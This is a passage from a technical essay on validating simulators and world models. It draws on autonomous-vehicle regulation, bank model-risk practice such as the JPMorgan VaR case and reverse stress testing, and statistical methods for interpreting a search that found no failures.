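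Engineers who replay only the worst simulated cases could conclude that their simulator is pessimistic and relax their safety margins, which would be a mistake. In the pedestrian study, both unsafe cases were milder on average on the track than in simulation, by 1.4 m and 0.5 m. Four of the other five cases were also milder, so the simulator may have been pessimistic about this crossing. Seven hand-picked cases can't distinguish that from the effect of selecting the worst cases.

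A random sample of cases could be used to estimate the simulator's average error, because selection doesn't distort it. Rerunning the selected cases with new random seeds, as in the PushT experiments, removes only the part of the error that was due to chance. If the simulator makes the same mistake every time, the case will look just as bad on the rerun. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) is one sign that the field still lacks agreed statistical methods.

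### Why safe cases belong in the replay

If testers replay only the simulated failures on the track, they can find false alarms but not dangers that the simulator missed. There may be more missed dangers than false alarms, because far more simulated cases pass than fail.

The pedestrian study's counts allow a rough estimate of how many dangerous cases the simulator missed. If 62.5% of the 26 simulated failures are real, about 16 of them are dangerous. If one in 15 of the remaining 1,268 cases is also unsafe on the track, the simulator passed about 85 more. This second figure is very uncertain, since the confidence interval for the one-in-15 rate is 0.2% to 32%, or about two to about 400 cases. It is probably also too high, because ten of the 15 runs came from marginal cases that the researchers chose for being close to failures. A team that replayed only the two simulated failures tested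 on the track would have had no estimate of the cases the simulator missed.

Testers who replayed only the failures predicted for the navigation robot described earlier would have found the simulator right 95% of the time. They would have missed that the robot also failed in nearly half of the cases where the simulator predicted no failure.

Testers should pick some safe cases at random and others because the safety claim depends on them. Marginally safe cases are also useful, since a small error in the simulator is enough to misclassify them.

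### Small cars and more recent work

Most university groups cannot afford track tests with full-size cars, so some use model cars. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a 1:16 scale car with its simulated twin. Three neural networks each steered it around a closed track with no traffic. The researchers gave the simulated camera the same field of view and focal length as the real one, and calibrated the steering so that the maximum angle was 25° in both.

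The networks' steering predictions were statistically indistinguishable in the two settings, but the cars' paths differed significantly. Each steering decision changes the next camera image, so small differences can build up. A test that only checks a network's predictions on single images would have missed the difference in paths.

Corrupted camera images caused more failures, and more serious ones, on the real car than in simulation. Adversarial images, which an attacker designs to mislead the network, caused fewer failures there. A single figure for the simulator's accuracy would not have shown that it underestimated failures in the first case and overestimated them in the second.

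Stocco and colleagues also found that they could halve the number of physical tests by using the networks' uncertainty in simulation to decide which ones to run. This is useful, but it has the same weakness as replaying only failures, because a network can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low. They measured the gap indirectly, because the model car had no position sensor. They trained another network to estimate the car's position from camera images, and errors in that network could account for some of the measured gap.

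Researchers have since improved the languages for describing scenarios. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) works with OpenSCENARIO DSL, which, like Scenic, lets testers describe a family of situations instead of a single one. The 2026 drone study described earlier follows the pedestrian study more directly, because its researchers also replayed simulated failures in the field.

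*Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features* (2026) compares virtual and physical tests of driver-assistance systems, with the goal of approving them through virtual tests alone. Good agreement on the standard approval tests would be a reason to simulate those tests, but it would be weak evidence that the simulation is accurate in other situations.

### What vehicle rules require

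In the European Union, manufacturers of fully automated vehicles can use simulation as evidence for approval only if they show that the simulator is credible. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires them to put the evidence in a "simulation handbook", which must:

- state what the simulator is for, what it assumes and where its limits are;
- compare simulated and real results, using measures such as detection rates, positions over time or the moment when braking starts;
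- justify the tolerance between simulation and reality as acceptable for the purpose of the test;
- identify the parameters that affect the results most;
- estimate the uncertainty in the results, with safety margins where they are needed.

The regulation leaves manufacturers to define the maximum gap in their own analysis. They also choose the scenarios for the comparison, but these must cover as much as possible of the conditions for which the simulator will supply evidence. The approval authority reviews the documents and may choose to carry out physical tests.

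One clause comes close to falsification by requiring manufacturers to show that they explored the simulator's inputs widely enough to find combinations that make it unstable or unrealistic. However, a simulator can be stable and realistic but still wrong, as the braking model was on the slippery patch. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking but did not change the credibility requirements. United Nations Regulation No. 171, on driver-assistance systems, has its own annex on the credibility of simulators.

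The newest rules come from the UN's forum for vehicle regulations. On 24 June 2026, it adopted a framework for driverless systems that calls for validated virtual test environments, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The framework has two parts. The first, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale under a 1958 agreement. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives those countries six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before late January 2027. The second is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. Each country then decides whether to bring it into national law, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

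A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) records that both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after launch than on fixed tests with a pass mark. According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft global regulation requires manufacturers to document each simulator's scope, limitations and sources of uncertainty, and to explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. The draft requires quality to be proportionate to the risk but sets no level of fidelity. London works for rFpro, which sells simulators and stands to gain from such rules.

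*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes Regulation No. 185 as requiring assessors to check that virtual, track and real-world tests together cover enough situations to support the safety case. This gives manufacturers a reason to test beyond typical driving, but even a simulator that covers every situation on a list can predict some of them wrongly.

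Assessors can also run confirmatory tests. According to a European Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), these may be virtual as long as they stay within what the simulator can handle. A confirmatory test in the manufacturer's own simulator can reveal a fault in the car, but finding an error in the simulator requires driving the real car.

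## Organise independent challenge, with banks as the example

Under the vehicle rules, a manufacturer builds its own simulator, chooses the scenarios for checking it and sets the tolerance. It can start selling sooner if the simulator passes, so it has a conflict of interest. Banks have had the same conflict for decades. A model that predicts small losses lets a bank lend or trade more with the same capital, so staff whose bonuses depend on lending and trading gain from trusting it.

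Bank regulators have mainly dealt with faulty models by having people other than a model's builders try to find its flaws. One well-documented failure was at JPMorgan Chase, which lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on a portfolio whose risk a new model had understated.

### Effective challenge

Bank regulators call this kind of testing "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines it as critical analysis by objective experts, who evaluate a model's risks and bring about changes throughout its life. They need three things:

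- the expertise to criticise the model;
- enough independence to stay objective;
- the standing and influence to force a change.

Each condition matters for the braking car. A tester who knows nothing about tyres might never question a friction coefficient of 0.8. The engineer who chose 0.8 has a reason to defend it. A junior tester might find the slippery patch and report it, but the company might launch the car anyway.

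In April 2011, guidance known as SR 11-7 made effective challenge a guiding principle of US bank supervision. In the covering letter, the Federal Reserve said that effective challenge depended on "incentives, competence, and influence". On 17 April 2026, three US agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, introduced in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance keeps the concept, but lists independence where SR 11-7 listed incentives. SR 11-7 explained that testers' incentives depend on pay and company culture as well as on separation from the developers. For example, a tester in a separate department can still have a bonus that depends on the bank's profits. The new guidance does mention misaligned incentives between developers and validators as an example of a conflict of interest that banks should manage.

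It also says that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk staff. A separate department can indeed do poor work. But an outsider can check who reports to whom much more easily than how rigorous the review was, so a bank that drops the separation makes its reviews harder to trust.

SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and banks won't face supervisory criticism just for departing from it. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers other AI models, such as a neural network that estimates a borrower's chance of default. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of US national banks, announced plans to ask for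 information about banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published its own principles in 2023, in a supervisory statement called SS1/23. One of its five principles asks for validation that provides "ongoing, independent, and effective challenge". The two documents differ in several ways:

| | US guidance, SR 26-2 | UK statement, SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|
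| Main audience | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks with permission to calculate capital requirements using their own models |
| Outputs that count as a model's | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative or qualitative outputs |
| Generative and agentic AI | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Responsibility | Clear roles, which the bank assigns | A named senior manager |
| Status | No criticism for non-compliance alone | The PRA's expectations, against which banks assess themselves |

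The UK version of the rules is the better starting point for world models, because many learned simulators are generative models and some output video rather than a number.

### Challenger models

A challenger model is a rival that testers run on the same cases as the main model. SR 26-2 suggests comparing models this way when a theoretical review would be impractical.

Suppose a bank's main model predicts mortgage losses from unemployment alone. Another team builds a challenger that also uses house prices, because borrowers who lose their jobs can't repay by selling if the house is worth less than the loan. The two models give these losses:

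| Case | Main model | Challenger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment 5%, house prices steady | €100m | €105m | €5m |
| Unemployment 10%, house prices steady | €175m | €185m | €10m |
| Unemployment 10%, house prices down 20% | €175m | €300m | €125m |

The models' estimates in the last row differ by €125 million, so at least one model must be off by at least €62.5 million, whatever the real loss would be. If the bank's safety argument can tolerate an error of up to €50 million, at least one model is too inaccurate to support it. In general, when two models differ by more than 2ε, at least one has an error larger than ε.

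The testers know this without any outside reference, but they need one to find out which model is wrong. They could look at records from a region where unemployment rose while house prices fell. The challenger is mainly useful for working out which records to look for. An optimizer can help by searching for the cases where the models disagree most, just as it searches for the largest discrepancy between a simulator and a reference.

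Agreement between models is much weaker evidence because they may share an error, as the five friction models fitted to low-speed stops did. Two loss models fitted to the same ten years without a recession could agree closely and both badly underestimate losses in a recession.

SR 26-2 covers this under "aggregate risk", which includes reliance on common assumptions, data or methods. Such reliance is harder to detect when a bank buys models or data, because the seller may not disclose the code or data behind them. Two teams in a bank could buy different products without knowing that both came from the same records.

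A good challenger therefore uses different data and a different method, even if it is less accurate overall. It can be a simple model, or the old model that the new one is meant to replace.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

Value-at-risk, or VaR, is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. In the version used here, the loss should exceed the estimate on about one trading day in 20. Banks use VaR to limit how much risk their traders can take.

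JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's surplus deposits. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In January 2012, the office's VaR pushed the whole bank over its $125 million VaR limit, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. At the end of that month, the bank adopted a new VaR model for the office, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million.

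The change came from the new model, not from a safer portfolio. The net face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion to $157 billion during the first quarter. On 10 May, the bank announced that it had gone back to the old model, which raised the office's average VaR for that quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

The bank's own inquiry, the *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013), found that the model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum instead. If a rate rises from 100 to 104, the intended result is 4/102, or 3.9%, but the spreadsheet gives 4/204, or 2.0%. The task force thought this probably halved the model's estimate of volatility. The error may not have caused the whole fall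 in VaR, because the office had expected the new method to give lower figures anyway.

A standard back-test, in which testers count how often real losses exceeded the model's estimate, could have exposed an error of that size. If daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution and the model halves their volatility, losses will exceed its VaR on about one day in five, or about 12 times in 60 trading days. With a correct model, the expected number is three, and 12 or more would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 such periods. But according to the task force, the bank's Model Review Group required only limited back-testing and didn't analyse the results properly.

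The reviewers could also have used the old model as a challenger, but they decided against comparing its results with the new model's because the new one was more sophisticated and should therefore be more accurate. The results differed by $66 million, so at least one model was wrong by $33 million or more. The comparison wouldn't have shown which, and the office's staff believed that the old model exaggerated the risk. Still, such a large gap was a reason to investigate before approving the new model.

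None of the three conditions for effective challenge held up well:

- **Expertise:** the model's developer had never built a VaR model before and didn't get the help that he had asked for.
- **Independence:** the developer worked for the office that needed a lower VaR, and the office pressed the reviewers to finish quickly. The task force found some evidence that they sped up as a result.
- **Standing:** the reviewers noted that the manual process was error-prone and called for the office to automate it. They approved the model anyway, and nobody checked whether the automation had happened.

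SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months by then, so written principles were not enough. A correct VaR might not have been enough either, because the bank largely ignored other evidence of danger. The Senate report counted more than 330 breaches of the portfolio's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012.

JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a notice to investors, lists the changes a board committee recommended. The committee wanted the board to make clear what it expected of risk staff's "capabilities, stature, and independence", which are nearly the same three conditions. It also called for more systematic reports to the board's risk committee on model approvals and significant model risk. The bank would need the risk committee's agreement to hire or fire its chief risk officer, and the risk committee would have a say in the officer's pay. These protections are sensible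 because a tester has little power to stop a model if the traders' boss can fire the tester's boss.

The board also halved the chief executive's pay, from $23 million for 2011 to $11.5 million for 2012, and the bank reclaimed pay from the people most directly involved. These penalties came after the loss, though they may make managers more careful in future. Reviewers need a reason to object before a loss, while everyone else still expects the model to make money.

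### Reverse stress testing

An ordinary stress test starts with a scenario, such as a recession, and calculates the bank's loss. A reverse stress test starts with the loss and works backwards to find what could cause it, so the bank can't choose a mild scenario and report that it survived.

Many scenarios could cause the same loss, so testers need a way to choose among them. In *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026) look for the most probable scenario that takes a bank's capital below a set level. Adaptive stress testing similarly searches for the most likely failure of a control system.

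In the simplest case, a formula gives the answer. Let x be a list of shocks, such as a rise in unemployment and a fall in house prices, each measured in standard deviations from its expected value. The loss is linear:

L(x) = bᵀx = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each b is the loss per standard deviation of that shock. If the shocks follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, the probability density of a scenario falls as its distance from the expected values grows:

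distance(x) = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x)

This distance takes account of correlation, so two shocks that usually occur together count as less surprising than two that don't. The most probable scenario with a loss of ℓ is the one that minimises the distance while keeping bᵀx = ℓ. The method of Lagrange multipliers shows that the minimum occurs where Σ⁻¹x is a multiple of b, so x must be a multiple of Σb. Choosing the multiple that makes the loss equal ℓ gives

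x* = ℓ Σb / (bᵀΣb), at a distance of ℓ / √(bᵀΣb)

Suppose a bank loses €200 million for each standard deviation of unemployment and €100 million for each standard deviation of house prices. In units of €100 million, b = (2, 1). Both shocks have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The testers want to know what would cost the bank €600 million, so ℓ = 6. The calculation is:

Σb = (2 + 0.5, 1 + 1) = (2.5, 2)

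bᵀΣb = 2 × 2.5 + 1 × 2 = 7

x* = (6/7) × (2.5, 2) = (2.14, 1.71)

distance = 6/√7 = 2.27

The most probable way to lose €600 million is for unemployment to rise by 2.14 standard deviations while house prices fall by 1.71. The table compares this with other scenarios that cause the same loss:

| Unemployment shock | House-price shock | Distance | Probability density, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
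| 2.14 | 1.71 | 2.27 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.31 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.46 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 6 | 6.93 | About 1 in 2 billion |

A bank that tested only a rise in unemployment (the third row) would conclude that a €600 million loss needed a much more unusual event than it really does. The second row is almost as probable as the first, so testers shouldn't prepare for just one scenario. Hurlin and colleagues therefore collect the most probable scenario along with others that are nearly as probable, even when those describe a quite different crisis.

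In this linear case, the distance also gives the chance of losing €600 million or more through any combination of shocks. That is the chance that a normal variable exceeds its average by at least 2.27 standard deviations, about one in 86. It would be about one in 274 if the shocks were uncorrelated, and one in 49 if their correlation were 0.9. Shocks that seem only loosely related in ordinary years may move together in a crisis, in which case a bank that estimates the correlation from ordinary years will understate the danger.

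Real loan losses aren't linear. Hurlin and colleagues calculate how a scenario changes each borrower's chance of default and the share of each loan the bank would lose, and use these to work out the bank's capital ratio. An optimizer then has to search for the most probable scenario that breaches the limit.

The limit needs to be defined carefully. Supervisors measure a bank's strength by its core capital (CET1) ratio, which is its best-quality capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) asked banks to consider a fall in this ratio of 300 basis points, or three percentage points. Hurlin and colleagues present their threshold as a counterpart to the ECB's, but define it as a fall of 3% of the starting ratio. For a bank that starts at 16%, the ECB's threshold is 13% and theirs is 15.52%. In the linear formula, this smaller fall would make the scenario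 only about a sixth as severe.

### The ECB's exercise in 2026

The ECB gave this task to 110 banks and told them to base their scenarios on geopolitical events. It chose 300 basis points as a conservative figure, somewhat above the typical fall in past crises, according to ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026). In EU banking sectors that lost capital, the median fall in a year had been about 225 to 250 basis points. About a fifth of the banks chose a higher target than the ECB required.

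Each bank designed its own scenario and calculated the effects with its own models. It couldn't assume new government support. The ECB asked for the scenario most relevant to the bank, not the most likely one, so the results aren't solutions to the formula above. Banks often chose wars, supply disruptions, sanctions and cyberattacks, and about a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

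Most banks connected the events to their losses in a reasonable way, but the ECB found several weaknesses:

- Some models reacted far too much or too little to changes in the economy, or in the wrong direction. In some cases, losses on bad loans fell under stress.
- In some simulations, the losses had no clear connection to the bank's most important and vulnerable loans.
- Some banks expected to keep expanding their business through a systemic crisis.
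- Several projected no meaningful strain on their liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets that they need to meet withdrawals, despite a large loss of capital.
- Some relied on rescue plans that might not work in a crisis, such as raising capital while markets were falling.

If a model predicts that loan losses will fall when unemployment rises, the prediction is suspicious even without a real recession to compare it with. The same is true of a model that predicts a collision will create momentum. But the exercise included no way to check what each bank would really lose in a war.

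Each bank's model also left out what the other banks would do, so rescue plans that looked sensible individually could fail together. Forty percent of the banks planned to sell loans or other assets, and 59% planned to cut dividends or other payouts. One bank can often find a buyer for its loans, but prices would fall if dozens tried to sell at once. Cars with the same route planner could make a similar mistake if they all took the same empty side road.

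The ECB's report notes that some banks needed implausibly severe shocks to reach the target. This could mean that a bank has little risk, or that its model isn't sensitive enough to the scenario. The result alone can't show which. If a model wrongly halves both sensitivities in the earlier example, to (1, 0.5), the formula gives a scenario of (4.29, 3.43), and its distance doubles to 4.54. The chance of losing €600 million then appears to be about one in 350,000, when it is really one in 86. A bank that truly had half the exposure would get the same result.

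A reverse stress test is a form of system falsification, because it searches inside the bank's own model. To tell whether the model is insensitive or the risk is low, testers have to compare its results with something outside it, such as losses from past recessions, a challenger model or results from banks with similar loans. The ECB was well placed to compare banks because it had results from 110 of them.

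The ECB can also consider serious weaknesses in a bank's testing when it decides how much capital the bank must hold, though the exercise doesn't automatically change that amount.

### Using these methods for other world models

The banks' organisation is the easiest thing to copy. A developer of robots or self-driving cars can assign a separate team to refute its world model and give that team its own search budget, access to the reference and the power to delay a launch. The team's pay shouldn't depend on the launch date. Someone must also check that the problems it finds are fixed, because JPMorgan's reviewers identified a real weakness and nobody checked that the office had fixed it.

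SR 26-2 also expects banks to validate a model before first use in most cases, and calls for tighter limits or closer monitoring if a bank urgently needs to use the model sooner. It recommends further analysis when a bank uses a model for a new purpose. A record of which models are in use, with their data and assumptions, would help a carmaker notice if its braking system, route planner and test simulator all depend on the same friction figures.

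Reverse stress testing gives testers of the car a useful way to frame the question. They can start with a 10 m overshoot and look for the most probable combination of wet roads and worn tyres that would cause it. The formula is less useful because braking distance isn't linear in friction, and nobody has a reliable joint distribution for every condition on the road.

Banks have advantages that other developers lack. A VaR model makes a new prediction every trading day, which can soon be checked against the market. Few safety models get such frequent feedback on dangerous cases. Banks don't get it for severe recessions either, so their stress-test models are closer to the usual situation. A bank can also hold extra capital against errors in its models, because an unexpected loss of €100 million uses up €100 million of capital whatever caused it. A car can allow for errors by keeping a longer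 stopping distance, but it can't hold a reserve that would undo a collision.

The JPMorgan case also matters because traders look for profit within a VaR limit, which gives them a reason to prefer positions whose risk the model underestimates, whether or not they know about the error. The route planner likewise picked the slippery patch because the model predicted that the road was safe. An independent team that checks a representative set of positions could miss the ones that traders will find most attractive. The team also has to search, as traders would, for the positions with the highest expected profit within the limit.

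## Judge what a search that found nothing shows

Suppose an independent team attacks the car's world model for a month and finds no prediction that is wrong by more than ε. This is a clean search, meaning an adversarial search that found no failure. The model may be accurate, or the team may have missed the inputs on which it fails. How strongly the result supports the model's accuracy depends largely on how the team chose its inputs.

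### Random tests and the 3/n rule

Random tests are the simplest case. Testers draw n inputs independently from the conditions of ordinary use, and all n pass. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, so p ≈ 3/n

A run of 300 passes with no failures supports the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. Supporting a limit of one in a million takes about three million passes. If the developers retrain the model, the count starts again from zero.

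*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for averages, to give a different bound for tests that all pass. This bound requires about 18,400 passes to support the same 1%, because the inequality doesn't account for how little the results vary when failures are rare.

The 3/n rule covers only the distribution the testers sampled. One ordinary stop in a thousand was on the slippery patch, so 300 random stops would miss the patch 74% of the time. The testers would then correctly conclude that the model is badly wrong on fewer than 1% of ordinary stops, but the planner's route crosses the patch on every trip.

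In a similar case from the falsification competition, random search made ten runs of 1,500 simulations without finding a violation of the requirement that the car's speed stay below 120. By the 3/n rule, fewer than about 0.02% of such random inputs break the limit, but holding the accelerator down for 20 seconds breaks it every time.

### Why an adaptive search gives no such bound

The derivation raises (1 − p) to the power n, which is correct only if the tests are independent draws. An adaptive search chooses each input based on earlier scores, so its tests aren't independent. If it gets stuck and tries 300 nearly identical inputs, the 300 passes provide little more evidence than one.

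In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) point out that falsification methods are fast because they sample selectively, which also means they offer no guarantee when the budget runs out. The reinforcement-learning tool CRLFal was far better than random search at finding violations of the speed limit. But if it had found none, there would be no standard formula for estimating a failure rate from its simulations.

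Testers can have both by splitting the budget. They draw 300 inputs at random before the search begins, keep them regardless of what the search finds, and report the results from the random inputs separately from those of the search.

### Covering the input space

Coverage measures describe how thoroughly the tests fill the set of valid inputs, without assuming how often each input occurs. The survey describes two, dispersion and star discrepancy. Dispersion is the distance from the most isolated untested point to its nearest test. If testers brake from 5, 10 and 25 m/s in a range of 0 to 30 m/s, the most isolated speed is 17.5 m/s, and the dispersion is 7.5 m/s. Star discrepancy compares the share of tests in a region with the region's share of the space. In the braking example, the speeds between 10 and 25 m/s make up half of the space but contain no tests.

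Testers can also count combinations of parameter values. Ten conditions with two values each, such as wet or dry and loaded or empty, have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests can include every pair of values. Those six tests are an efficient substitute for all 1,024 if no failure needs more than two conditions at once. They could easily miss a failure that needs a wet road, worn tyres and a steep slope together.

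High coverage isn't evidence of safety unless the coverage measure tracks what causes failures. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) studied fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Over 72 hours, coverage (the share of code the inputs reached) stayed mostly flat while the measures of bugs kept changing, so a team that stopped when coverage levelled off would have stopped too early.

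### When a grid amounts to a proof

Coverage becomes a proof if testers know how fast the discrepancy can change. Suppose it can't change by more than L per unit of distance between inputs, and every valid input lies within a distance r of a test. Then, for every input x,

D(x) ≤ (largest measured discrepancy) + L × r

On one uniform road, suppose the largest measured error is 2 m and the error can't change by more than 1 m for each 1 m/s of speed. If ε is 4.5 m, r can be up to 2.5 m/s. Four test stops, from 2.5, 7.5, 12.5 and 17.5 m/s, are then enough to prove the claim for every speed up to 20 m/s.

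The number of tests needed grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Trying every combination of ten levels of each of ten inputs takes ten billion tests, or about 317 years at one second each. Halving the spacing between levels would multiply the number of tests by about a thousand.

The limit L is also hard to justify. The slopes between tested points show only that L is at least as large as the steepest of them. For a hand-written model, testers may be able to derive L from the equations, but they need a limit for the reference as well. At the edge of the slippery patch, the real braking distance jumps from 25.5 m to 40.8 m, so no finite L holds along that road.

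### Partitioning the space with Part-X

Part-X spends its tests less evenly than a grid and replaces the known L with a statistical model. It works as follows:

1. It runs some tests in a region and fits a Gaussian process to their robustness values.
2. If the predicted values are confidently positive throughout the region, it classes the region as safe. If they are confidently negative, it classes it as failing.
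3. Otherwise it cuts the region into smaller ones and repeats the process in each.
4. It keeps running some tests in the classified regions, and reopens any region whose new results contradict its class.

When the budget runs out, Part-X estimates the share of the input space that causes failures, with upper and lower confidence limits. This share is measured by volume, so it equals the failure rate in use only if every input is equally likely.

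Part-X assumes that the robustness value varies continuously within small regions and that the Gaussian process describes it well. When these assumptions fail, its limits on the share of inputs that fail can be wrong, as the 2026 competition shows. Khandait and colleagues report Part-X's 95% limits for each requirement but don't analyse them in depth. With step-shaped inputs, Part-X found a violation of the second-gear requirement in all ten runs, after 67 simulations on average, yet its upper limit on the share of inputs that fail was zero. Random search also found a violation in every run, after 74 simulations on average, which suggests that more than 1% of inputs fail.

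The likely cause is the flat scores that gear requirements produce. A Gaussian process fitted to nearby points with identical positive scores will predict that everything between those points is safe. Before relying on a limit like this, testers should check it against plain random tests, as they can here.

### Estimating undiscovered failures

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a method from ecology. An ecologist who keeps catching insects of species not yet in the collection can infer that many more remain. Böhme treated each input to a program as an insect. Its "species" was the path that it took through the program's code, together with whether the program crashed. If f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in n inputs, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input belongs to a new species is

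f₁ / n

This is because, if we remove one input at random from the record, the chance that no other input belongs to its species is f₁/n. An input is therefore new compared with all the others roughly that often.

Böhme ran a fuzzer on a library that reads images, and it found no crashes:

| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Estimated chance of a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million |
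| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million |

Any crash would have counted as a new species, so the chance that the next input causes a crash should be no higher than these figures.

Testers of a world model could classify each run by its sequence of events, such as a skid followed by a gear change, and by whether the discrepancy exceeded ε. Counting only failures wouldn't work, because a search that found none would give an estimate of zero whether it ran ten tests or ten million.

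The estimate is too high on average, which is the cautious direction, but it isn't a confidence limit. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs. With 25 user reports, the estimate averaged 0.293 and the true chance of meeting an unseen bug averaged 0.277, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples.

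Counting parts of the code instead of whole paths causes a different problem, because one run can reach many new parts at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example with 100 runs and 1,021 parts that were each reached by only one run. The formula gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the runs that reached any such part. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03.

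The method fails more seriously when the search is adaptive. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and vary them, so the chance of finding a particular error rises during the search. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for random inputs substantially underestimate the risk in such searches. An engineer who trusted them might stop orders of magnitude too early. Estimators meant for adaptive fuzzing aren't reliable yet either. Lee and Böhme tested three of them on eight programs. One gave estimates that were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and the other two gave estimates that were typically too high, by factors of about 30 and 70.

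Even a correct estimate covers only what more of the same search would find. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states that its security estimate applies only to an attacker whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. The estimate therefore leaves out failures that appear only under stronger optimization.

### Estimating the failure probability

If testers have a disturbance model, they can estimate how often failures happen in use, but plain random simulation needs a huge number of runs when failures are rare. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error Models* (2022) calculates that an estimate accurate to about 1% takes around 10,000 observed failures, or ten billion simulations at a failure rate of one in a million.

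Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. If p(x) is the real probability of an input and q(x) is its probability in the simulation, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the failing runs

Suppose the lead car brakes hard on 1% of real trips, and testers raise this to 50% in simulation. If 100 of 1,000 simulated trips end in a collision after hard braking, each counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a collision. The estimated rate is 100 × 0.02/1,000, or one collision in 500 trips.

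The method assumes that q gives every kind of failure a reasonable chance to appear. Suppose another car cutting in causes a collision on a further one in 500 real trips, but on only one in 100,000 trips in the altered simulation. In 99% of experiments with 1,000 simulated trips, no such collision will occur, and the estimate will be half the true rate. In the other 1%, a single collision will count as 200 and make the estimate about 50 times too high, which brings the average across all experiments up to the true rate.

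*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes a remedy, which is to build q around the most likely scenario in each separate group of failures. This requires finding all the groups first, and a team whose search found no failures hasn't found any. The variance of the estimate also grows roughly exponentially with the number of inputs, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, though a well-designed q reduces it.

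*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) is meant for simulators that are too slow for thousands of runs. It fits a statistical model to a small number of runs and does the importance sampling on that model, which takes almost no computation. Like Part-X, it can miss a narrow failure between the tested inputs. The failure won't appear in the statistical model, so the estimate will count that area as safe.

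Both methods are better suited to a search that found a few rare failures than to one that found none. If no run fails, importance sampling gives an estimated failure rate of zero, which puts no upper bound on the true rate.

### Planting faults to test the search

Testers can also measure how good the search is by planting faults in the world model. Someone outside the search team alters the model in 20 places so that its predictions there are wrong by more than ε. For the car, this could mean changing the model's friction on roads where the testers already have good measurements. The team then searches as usual, without knowing how many faults there are or where.

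Suppose the team finds 16 of the 20 planted errors. The recovery rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%. If the team also found eight real errors, and these were as easy to find as the planted ones, the model probably had about 8/0.8 = 10 real errors, so about two are left.

This calculation doesn't work for a clean search, because 0/0.8 is zero however poor the search was. The testers should instead ask how likely the search was to miss a real error. Suppose they thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance that the model had one serious error, and otherwise none. The search would miss it 20% of the time, so the chance that it exists is now

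(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%

If the true recovery rate is 56%, the answer is about 31%.

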